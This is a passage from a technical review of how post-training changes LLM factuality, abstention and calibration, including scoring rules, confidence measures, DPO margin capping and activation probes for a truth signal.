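So post-training made these forecasts much worse, and the control makes a general loss of numerical skill unlikely. It is unclear which part of post-training was responsible. Merrill and colleagues write that the comparison combines the effects of RLHF, instruction tuning, safety filtering and format optimisation, and that Meta releases no intermediate checkpoints. Some of their tables label the difference "RLHF", which they warn is shorthand for all of these.

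Different bundles can also have opposite effects on the same base model. Hong and colleagues tested three tuned versions of Mistral 7B for factuality, averaging scores over tasks such as trivia questions and fact-checking. The score fell by 4.7 points in Mistral's own Instruct version and by 0.3 in Zephyr, but rose by 2.0 in OpenHermes. Across all seven pairs of base and tuned models they compared, factuality rose in four and fell in three, while faithfulness to a supplied text or instruction rose in five.

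The rise in faithfulness also needs careful interpretation, because that score includes tests of whether a model obeys formatting instructions, and a tuned model can improve on those without making fewer unsupported claims. In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) ran the leaderboard's tasks on a wider range of open models and found no consistent effect of instruction tuning. Tuning helped every model on TruthfulQA but none on TriviaQA.

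The nine exact pairs in the study by Zhou and colleagues cover two very different kinds of tuning. The tuned models in the three Llama 2 pairs had RLHF and safety training, while those in the six BLOOM pairs had only fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks. Pooling all nine would measure the effect of tuning in a broad sense.

### Few-shot prompts and chat templates

Researchers usually question a base model with a few-shot prompt: several solved examples followed by the new question. The model continues the pattern set by the examples, and the researcher cuts off the output after the first answer. Researchers can give an instruction-tuned model just the question, inside its chat template.

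This makes base and instruct models hard to compare. Merrill and colleagues gave both versions the same raw list of numbers, with no template or instructions, because base models don't reliably follow chat templates. But the instruct model was trained on a different format, and the researchers caution that the result may not hold with the structured prompts they used elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues instead prompted base and instruct models differently, giving each a suitable format, so any difference between the models may come from the prompts as well as the weights. The next section describes how to separate the effects of prompts and weights.

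Comparisons between models can be misleading even when every model gets the same few-shot prompt. In the leaderboard's version of TriviaQA, the prompt contained eight solved examples, and an answer scored a point only if it exactly matched an accepted one. Llama 2 7B got 9%. Vicuna 7B, a tuned version of the same model, got 56%, and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, got 39%. Tuning is very unlikely to have taught Vicuna that much trivia. More likely, Llama 2 gave many correct answers in a form that failed the exact match. The scores of Llama 2 13B and both Llama 2 chat models, which were also about 10%, support this explanation. Vicuna's factuality score is 11.3 points above Llama 2 7B's, and this task accounts for about 8 of those points.

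Small changes in wording also affect results. Zhou and colleagues used 15 natural phrasings of each task and averaged the results. Tuned models were less sensitive to phrasing than base models, so a study that uses a single prompt may underestimate a base model's performance more than that of its tuned version.

### Short answers and long answers

Short answers are easier to grade because they usually contain one claim, but they can be unrealistic. Orgad and colleagues note that many earlier studies used few-shot prompts or limited the model to a single token, whereas people let chatbots answer freely. Orgad and colleagues also let the models answer freely, with little or no instruction about length.

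When a model answers in free text, the researcher has to find the part that answers the question. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Where simple matching couldn't find that part, Orgad and colleagues had Mistral 7B Instruct extract it, and they dropped questions where the extraction failed. The answer's location also matters for reading activations. On TriviaQA, a probe on Mistral 7B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85 at the answer itself but only 0.71 at the last token of the reply. If one model is wordier than another, reading both at the last token could create a difference unrelated to what either model represents.

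A paragraph may mix true and false claims, so a single true-or-false label for the whole paragraph isn't very informative. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 factual claims from them and labelled each claim by hand. To compute semantic entropy, they generated questions to which each claim was a possible answer and had GPT-4 produce new answers. Regenerating a sentence wouldn't have worked, because the new sentence might cover someone's family instead of their profession, and the detector would count the change of subject as uncertainty.

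### How to score abstentions

Instruction-tuned models abstain much more often when the prompt lists abstaining as an allowed reply. Moon gave models short factual questions and told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below 75%. On average, the 12 checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the same line raised average abstention from 4% to 54%, and raised it from 1% to 81% for the final version of OLMo 2.

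A high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is weighing its own confidence. With the "I abstain" line in place, Moon raised the stated threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have made a model that followed the rule abstain more often. Abstention instead fell by 0.8 percentage points. It was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise, but raising the threshold didn't increase it without the line either.

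Once a model has abstained, the researcher must decide what that is worth. Kalai and colleagues give results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table adds an imaginary model that always abstains, and scores the same answers in three ways:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy, counting abstentions as errors | Accuracy on attempted questions | Right minus wrong |
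|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | 24% | −51 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | none attempted | 0 |

If abstentions count as errors, o4-mini ranks narrowly ahead. If abstentions are excluded, gpt-5-thinking-mini is far ahead. If each wrong answer loses a point, the model that never answers ranks first. All three rankings are valid, but the first scoring rule rewards guessing, and the second would give a high score to a model that answered only one very easy question. A study should report the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions so that readers can apply their own rule.

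The penalty for a wrong answer sets the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains on average by answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, as in the table's last column. At $t = 0.75$ it is 3 points, and the scores fall to −56 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −201 for o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues propose putting such a threshold in the prompt, so that the model has the information it needs to decide. Moon's results suggest that small open models make little use of it.

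Abstentions are harder to compare between base and tuned models. Zhou and colleagues sorted replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Tuned models gave more correct answers than base models, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided fewer questions. But the avoidant category included continuations that weren't answers, such as when a base model responds to a question by writing more questions, without expressing any doubt. Some of the decline in avoidance therefore probably reflects models learning to answer questions rather than losing caution.

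Researchers who leave abstentions out of the data, as Orgad and colleagues did with refusals, don't have to decide how to score them, but this can bias a comparison between models. If a tuned model declines the hardest questions and its base model attempts them, the tuned model is scored on easier questions. Comparing the two only on questions that both attempted, and reporting how many questions that excludes, reduces the bias.

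Graders also differ in what they count as abstaining. Moon's main grader was a language model that judged the content of the whole reply, while a simpler program looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language model matched the carefully checked labels 97% of the time and the program 84%. For OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all abstentions lacked such a phrase there, so the program recorded almost none. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders also make mistakes, occasionally accepting a wrong answer that is a bluff. It is worth checking a sample of the grades by hand for each model tested.

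### From open models to the leading closed models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 are closed and much more capable, and some findings from the open models apply to them better than others. The effect of a scoring rule on rankings follows from arithmetic, so it applies to models of any size. Hallucination rates carry over least well, because they depend on how hard the questions are for the model being tested. Moon's checkpoints answered only 35% to 61% of questions correctly when told never to abstain, while Kalai and colleagues report that some models reach nearly 100% on SimpleQA. Studying errors in the strongest models requires harder questions, and those errors may have different causes.

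Some detection methods perform more consistently across models than others. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes that Farquhar and colleagues tested. The method also worked on biographies written by GPT-4, which is fairly good evidence that its success isn't limited to small models. But another detector, which uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, seemed to improve with model size, so the best detector for a 7-billion-parameter model may not be the best for a much larger one.

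How a model responds to instructions about uncertainty seems to carry over poorly from one model to another. On a harder set of questions, Moon's four final checkpoints and the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested all scored worse than if they had always abstained, at thresholds of both 75% and 90%. The frontier models abstained more at the higher threshold, but none of Moon's smaller models detectably did. Moon limits the conclusions to open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

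Greater capability doesn't always reduce errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger language models. Merrill and colleagues compared 27 models, most of them closed, on the simulated epidemics and found that more capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality. On the linear series, more capable models made better forecasts, with a correlation of +0.61. Testing only small models on one kind of series would not have revealed that the trend could reverse.

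Outsiders can repeat some of these experiments on closed models, including tests of abstention, stated confidence and agreement between sampled answers. But they generally can't read a closed model's activations, obtain its base version or compare its training stages. For questions that require this access, results from open models are the best public evidence, and checking them on the leading models requires the developers' cooperation.

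## Measuring how training changes the confidence of answers

Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer a question directly, and post-training often makes them overconfident. Researchers have reported this since 2022, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how they measure confidence. They can use the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement among several sampled answers, or a confidence percentage the model generates. Post-training can also improve a model's calibration while making its confidence less useful for spotting errors.

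### Ways to measure confidence

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of that exact wording, which can be much lower than the probability of the claim. A model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so no single one of these probabilities measures its confidence in Paris.

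Sampling avoids this problem. The researcher has the model answer the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share in the largest group as the confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question. If 35 of them name Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%, however the model phrases it. For most tasks they used another language model to group the answers, which can introduce errors. For example, if that model splits one answer into two groups, the tested model looks less confident than it is.

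Semantic entropy uses the same groups but measures how widely the answers spread across all of them:

$$-\sum_{c} P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

Here $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ has meaning $c$, which researchers can estimate from the share of samples with that meaning. If ten samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven agree and the other three share a different answer, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Researchers usually score entropy by AUROC rather than by calibration error because it isn't a percentage.

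Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage, or ask whether a proposed answer is true and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared both methods with sample agreement in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, using 1,500 questions from SimpleQA. They measured root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE), which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. Sample agreement had an error of 0.251, compared with 0.778 and 0.700 for the other two methods. Its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.559 and 0.596.

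The model's stated percentages clustered near 100% and were inconsistent with each other. When Matta and colleagues added up the probabilities it gave for different answers to the same question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average. Since at most one of those answers could be right, the percentages can't be read as probabilities.

Sampling also depends on a setting called temperature. Software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at $T = 1$, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while Matta and colleagues used $T = 0.5$. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, sampling at 0.5 changes them to about 84% and 16%, which makes the same model look more confident. Calibration errors measured at different temperatures therefore aren't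 directly comparable.

### How answer length distorts sequence confidence

The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $p(y\mid x)^{1/n}$ for an answer of $n$ tokens. This correction can overstate or understate confidence.

Suppose that a model gives a name in one token with a probability of 0.60. Its confidence is 0.60. Now suppose that it puts the same name in a 13-token sentence and is almost certain of the other 12 tokens, at 0.99 each:

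$$(0.60 \times 0.99^{12})^{1/13} \approx 0.95$$

The name's probability is no higher, but the measured confidence has risen from 0.60 to 0.95. Varied wording lowers measured confidence. If the name has a probability of 0.99 but each of ten surrounding tokens has only 0.75, because the model could have phrased the sentence in many ways, the measured confidence is about 0.77.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers with a geometric-mean confidence of at least 0.95. The base version of Mistral 7B answered in about 3 tokens and made 186 such errors. An SFT version answered in sentences, averaging 12.5 tokens when wrong, and made 13. The comparison reverses at a threshold of 0.80, where the SFT version made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341.

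To get around this, Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first token, which doesn't depend on the answer's length. It fell from 3.15 in the base model to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. But the DPO version's correct answers averaged 29 tokens and its wrong answers 41, and answers that long may well open with "The". In that case, low first-token entropy would reflect a predictable opening word rather than confidence in the fact. The measure is more convincing for answers that are little more than a name.

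### What the early studies found

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023), which plotted the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the version after reinforcement learning was clearly less so. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots in their 2025 paper. The plots cover only the choice among A, B, C and D, so they don't show how training affected the model's confidence in answers written in its own words.

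*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), from Anthropic, reported that pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions but poorly calibrated after RLHF. Raising the temperature largely corrected the RLHF models' calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu et al., 2025) cites both this study and the GPT-4 report as evidence that RLHF can make a model's output distribution "collapse".

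The temperature result suggests that RLHF exaggerated the models' preferences among answers without destroying the information in them. At a temperature of 2, a split of 95% to 5% becomes 81% to 19%, which is well calibrated if the model is right on 81% of such questions. With two options, though, raising the temperature doesn't change which questions the model is more confident about, so it can't help if the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. When Cox and colleagues tested sampled answers from GPT-3.5, the gains from changing the temperature came with a loss of accuracy.

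Another possible repair was to ask the tuned model how confident it was. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) studied this in models fine-tuned with human feedback. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), work of this kind shows that an instruction-tuned model's stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities. Matta and colleagues did not see the good calibration reported in earlier work, but they used a newer reasoning model and hard factual questions. Stated confidence is also difficult to compare across training stages, because a base model doesn't reliably give a percentage when asked.

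Few developers have published a before-and-after comparison like OpenAI's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The newer evidence on training therefore comes mainly from small and medium-sized open models.

### Why pretraining tends to produce calibrated answers

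Pretraining penalises a model for confidence that doesn't match the text. Consider questions on which a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70%, but the text supports that answer only 60% of the time. If there are just two possible answers, the model's average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can recognise which questions it applies to. Kalai and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why base models tend to be calibrated.

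Nakkiran and colleagues extend the idea to answers grouped by meaning. They consider adjustments that raise or lower the probability of every wording of a model's favoured answer, by an amount that depends on the model's confidence in it. They prove that the model is perfectly calibrated for these grouped answers exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds these adjustments, so they rely on the plausible but unproven assumption that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused.

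An adjustment's ease of learning depends on whether the model can predict its own answer before it writes the first token. Researchers tested this by giving Qwen2.5 base models a small trainable add-on and training it to predict the spread of each model's final answers to school maths problems. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted this spread well, as the theory implies.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument can apply to it too, but only for questions and answers like those in its training data. RLHF, DPO and RLVR have different objectives. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but doesn't prove the training must destroy it.

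### What post-training does to agreement among samples

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, covering trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single phrase or a full sentence. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

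They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This suggests that preference training was the main cause of the miscalibration in that model, but the comparison covers only one sequence of checkpoints.

Letting a model reason before answering also disturbs calibration, even without post-training. On school maths problems, the base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step. If 60% of a model's samples reach the right answer and the rest scatter among wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. When this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy approaches 100% while confidence stays far lower. A study that compares a base model answering directly with a tuned model that reasons first would therefore mix the effects of reasoning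 and training.

Cox and colleagues measured how well the spread of sampled answers separates right answers from wrong ones. They tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, taking 12 samples per question. They call the result calibration, but the measure is AUROC:

| Questions and sampling | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one phrasing | 0.875 | 0.792 |
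| TriviaQA, six phrasings | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions, one phrasing | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions, six phrasings | 0.779 | 0.731 |

On both datasets, the chat model's confidence predicted its errors less well than the base model's did. Spreading the 12 samples over six phrasings of the question closed about half the gap and made almost no difference to the base model. The chat model's answers were consistent within a phrasing but changed between phrasings, which explains part of the gap. Repeating a single phrasing would have hidden this uncertainty. As with other released pairs, RLHF may not be the only cause of the difference between the models.

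### How calibration can improve while ranking gets worse

Matta and colleagues report a case in which calibration improved but AUROC worsened. They compared Llama-3.1-70B with a Nemotron version of it, which they describe as differing only in RLHF, and measured confidence as the agreement among 16 samples. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, while AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

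For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 24 are right, and 70% confidence to the other 50, of which 16 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.42 and 0.38, so the RMSCE is 0.40. The AUROC is 0.58, since the more confident answers are right slightly more often.

Now suppose that training makes the model give every answer 75% confidence, while it still gets 40 right. The gap is 0.35 for all the answers, so the RMSCE improves to 0.35. But the AUROC drops to 0.50, because the model's confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

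The Llama result is weaker evidence about RLHF than it first appears. It rests on 200 questions, so chance could explain part of the change. The "before" figures are also identical to those Matta and colleagues give for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and they list no base model among those tested. Both models in the comparison had probably already been instruction-tuned. If so, the result shows the effect of further RLHF rather than the difference between a base model and a tuned one.

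### Separating the chat template from the weights

A tuned model may be overconfident because training changed its weights or because the chat template changes the context in which it answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in chat format, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart. The format seems to matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user.

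A researcher can separate the two effects by changing the prompt and the weights one at a time. Huang and colleagues tried this on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They gave base models an instruction and two solved examples. They gave tuned models the same instruction inside a chat template, then tested the tuned models again with only "Q:", the question and "A:". The table counts wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and its last column shows how much of the increase over the base model remained without the template.

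| Model | Base, solved examples | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare question | Increase remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, which is good evidence that changes to the weights contribute. But removing the template eliminated most of the increase for Llama and Qwen, so the counts for those models don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

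Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base model's prompt, but it lacks that prompt's instruction and solved examples. Either omission could change the wording of the answers and therefore the measured confidence. A cleaner test would give both models the same prompt with solved examples. Testing the base model with the chat template as well would complete the comparison, although some base models produce gibberish in that format.

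### How confident errors grow from stage to stage

Huang and colleagues also tested checkpoints from successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B on the same 22,267 questions. Average answer length stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens, so length causes little distortion. The last two columns are calculated from their published percentages.

| Stage | Wrong, confidence at least 0.95 | Right, confidence at least 0.95 | Share of confident answers that were right |
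|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | about 1,450 | 96% |
| SFT | 258 | about 2,950 | 92% |
| DPO | 621 | about 4,740 | 88% |
| RLVR | 852 | about 5,480 | 87% |

Confident errors rose at every stage, reaching more than 13 times the base model's number. Most of the answers that became confident were right, but confident errors grew faster, so a user who trusted every answer above the threshold would be wrong about 13% of the time instead of 4%. Since the model's recall on PopQA barely changed after SFT, the later stages probably added confidence rather than knowledge. Confident errors rose even in the last stage, RLVR, which rewarded maths and instruction-following, not answers to trivia questions.

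The threshold of 0.95 applies to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a three-token answer can meet it with a probability of about 0.86 for the whole answer. Accuracy above the threshold did fall from 96% to 87%, but this doesn't mean that the final model assigned a probability of 95% to answers that were right 87% of the time.

When Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors from Mistral 7B Instruct at a temperature of 0.7, the model repeated the same wrong answer 68% of the time. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on tuned ones. Farquhar and colleagues found 0.78 to 0.81 on tuned models, and the difference is probably due to which answers were tested. Huang and colleagues' detailed test of detectors included only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and repeated samples of such answers tend to agree whether they are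 right or wrong. Semantic entropy can therefore work well over a full set of questions and still miss the errors that a model repeats.

### How far to trust the numbers in *The Alignment Paradox*

The paper's main claim is that post-training multiplied confident errors by 10 to 35 in five pairs of models, but its tables are too inconsistent to support multipliers that precise. In the main results, the base version of Mistral 7B answers 52.3% of the questions correctly and the tuned version 41.6%. In the breakdown by dataset, the base version gets 28.5% on PopQA and 45.1% on TriviaQA, while the tuned version gets 38.2% and 59.6%. No average of 28.5 and 45.1 can be 52.3, and the tuned version is less accurate than the base version in the first table but more accurate in the second. The other pairs that appear in both tables show the same reversal.

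The counts of confident errors also differ within the paper. For Qwen3 8B, they rise from 50 to 1,768 in the main results, a factor of 35, but from 92 to 924 in the breakdown, a factor of 10. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has 38 confident errors in the main results, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in the test of Tülu 3 checkpoints. Differences in prompts might explain some of this, but the paper doesn't reconcile the figures.

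Any change in accuracy matters for both the size of the effect and its interpretation. If tuning made the models more accurate, some of their extra confidence was justified. If it made them less accurate, the overconfidence is worse than it appears from the error counts alone.

The evidence for the direction of the change is stronger. Confident errors increased in every pair and in every version of the counts. Two annotators checked 500 of the tuned models' confident errors and confirmed 493 as false, so faulty grading can't explain the increase. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among samples instead of token probabilities, and also found overconfidence in many tuned models.

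### Whether DPO increases confidence without limit

Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the growth at the DPO stage. DPO's loss depends on the margin $\Delta$, which measures how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The derivative of the loss with respect to this margin is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

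The logistic function $\sigma$ is positive for every finite input, so the derivative is always negative, and widening the margin always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues argue that when a model hasn't learned the relevant fact, minimising the loss makes it favour one answer more and more strongly, until it is nearly certain of that answer without any basis.

The derivative is correct, but it becomes very small as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is −0.05 at a margin of 0 and −0.0007 at a margin of 50, so a training run of ordinary length may stop long before the margin is extreme. The argument also holds only if each pair has a single verdict. If raters disagree about a pair, the best margin is finite.

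DPO's gradient never reaches zero, but this doesn't distinguish it from SFT, whose loss on a fixed answer also keeps falling as the answer's probability approaches 1. Huang and colleagues reply that SFT data contains varied wordings, which keeps the probabilities of individual tokens lower. That is plausible, but it means the explanation depends partly on the diversity of the data. The gradient also doesn't show that a larger margin on training pairs will make the model more confident about questions outside the training data. Only experiments can show that, and they give mixed results. On Qwen3 8B, DPO did not produce runaway growth in the gap between the model's top two choices for the first token.

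Their remedy is to cap the margin. The modified loss replaces $\beta\Delta$ with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a ceiling:

$$M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

$H_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the entropy of the starting model's first token, and $\ln|V|$ is the highest entropy possible with a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it no longer affects the weights. In the paper's main version, $M_0$ is 3.8 and $\gamma$ is 1. If the starting model is certain, training on a pair stops when the model's implied preference for the better answer reaches 98%. If the starting model's entropy is half the maximum, the ceiling is 2.3 and training stops at 91%. The method therefore trains the model toward a weaker preference where the starting model was unsure.

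Huang and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B Instruct, using 3,000 preference pairs:

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

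The headline reduction of 35% was measured after the eighth pass, when standard DPO was already clearly damaging the model. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The starting model already made 1,615 confident errors, so the cap mostly prevented further harm and did little to undo the overconfidence from earlier tuning. Between the first and tenth passes, calibration error rose from 0.279 to 0.363 with the cap and from 0.282 to 0.410 without it.

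In a short run, raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, may reduce confident errors as much as the cap does. When Huang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, models trained for one pass made 1,595 confident errors with standard DPO and 1,593 with the capped version. The cap's advantage is clearest when developers train for many passes or use a small $\beta$.

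## Reading a truthfulness signal from a model's activations

Errors that a model repeats across its samples may still be detectable from its activations. To check, researchers train a probe to predict a label such as true or false from the activations. A probe that scores well is fairly easy to train, but it is much harder to show that it detects truth rather than another feature that happened to accompany truth in the training data.

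### From labelled statements to a probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of them from tables of facts, using a value from the correct row for a true sentence ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and from another row for a false one ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran each sentence through a model, recorded the 4,096 activations of one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the sentence was true. They always tested the network on a topic left out of its training, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about that topic.

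Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% across models, compared with 50% for guessing. The same network reached only about 54% on representations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording alone probably wasn't enough to tell whether a statement was true. OPT-6.7B, one of the tested models, was also right about 54% of the time when asked whether the statements were true, even with solved examples in the prompt.

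Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model may have such a signal because representing a statement as false can help it predict the next words. For example, text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to say that people used to believe this. But the signal may come too late to prevent an error. Once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", there are few true ways to finish the sentence, and GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

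### Finding a direction

Many later studies use simpler probes that look for a truth direction, a line through activation space along which true and false statements separate. The simplest method takes the difference between two averages:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{true}}$ is the average activation over the true statements and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ the average over the false ones. The score of a new activation $x$ is its dot product with $\theta$.

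Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers. Activations for true statements average (2, 1) and those for false ones average (0, 1), so the direction from false to true is (2, 0). The cut-off is the score of the midpoint between the averages, (1, 1), which is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. A new activation of (1.6, 3) scores 2 × 1.6 + 0 × 3 = 3.2, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Some researchers first subtract the average of all the activations from each one, which moves the cut-off to zero when half the statements are true.

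This probe ignores the second coordinate, which is sometimes a mistake. Suppose that within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, for reasons unrelated to truth, such as the topic. A false statement whose second coordinate is 3, two above average, would then typically have a first coordinate of 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The new activation has exactly the coordinates expected of such a false statement.

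Multiplying $\theta$ by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the coordinates vary together within each class, corrects for this. In the example, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ points along (1, −0.8). Relative to the midpoint, the new activation is (0.6, 2), so its score is 0.6 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, and the probe now classifies it as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression, the most common way to fit a linear probe, finds this corrected direction if it has unlimited data and the two classes have the same covariance.

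So logistic regression can classify statements more accurately when they resemble its training data. But its direction includes a correction for the second feature, which may not suit a new dataset. The direction is also a less natural estimate of how true statements differ from false ones, which matters if the researcher wants to change the activations as well as classify statements.

Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities $p$ and $q$ of being true, training minimises

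$$(p + q - 1)^2 + \min(p, q)^2.$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is smallest when one of them is 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change the loss, so the researcher still needs some way to decide which end of the direction means "true". Azaria and Mitchell add that CCS needs two versions of every statement and training data on the same topic as the test.

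On the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested, Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the three methods were about equally good at classifying new kinds of statements. The directions they found differed more in how much they affected the model's output.

### Testing whether the direction affects the output

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark first applied activation patching to find the activations that most affected the output. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. Then they repeated the Chicago run while copying in activations from the Toronto run, one layer and one token at a time, and recorded how far each copy moved the output toward "TRUE".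 Apart from those at the city's name and the last token of the prompt, the copies with the largest effect were at the end of the statement, including its full stop. A truth signal could plausibly be there, since the model has processed the whole statement by then.

Next they added the truth direction to those activations while the model judged a false statement. In the two-dimensional example, adding (2, 0) moves the average false statement from (0, 1) to (2, 1), the position of the average true one. They took directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish words, so the direction had to work on a new subject. Their measure, the normalised indirect effect, is

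$$\frac{d_{\text{shifted}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}},$$

where each $d$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If true statements average 0.6, false ones −0.4, and false ones with the added direction 0.2, the effect is 0.6. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as real true ones. The same calculation works in reverse for true statements.

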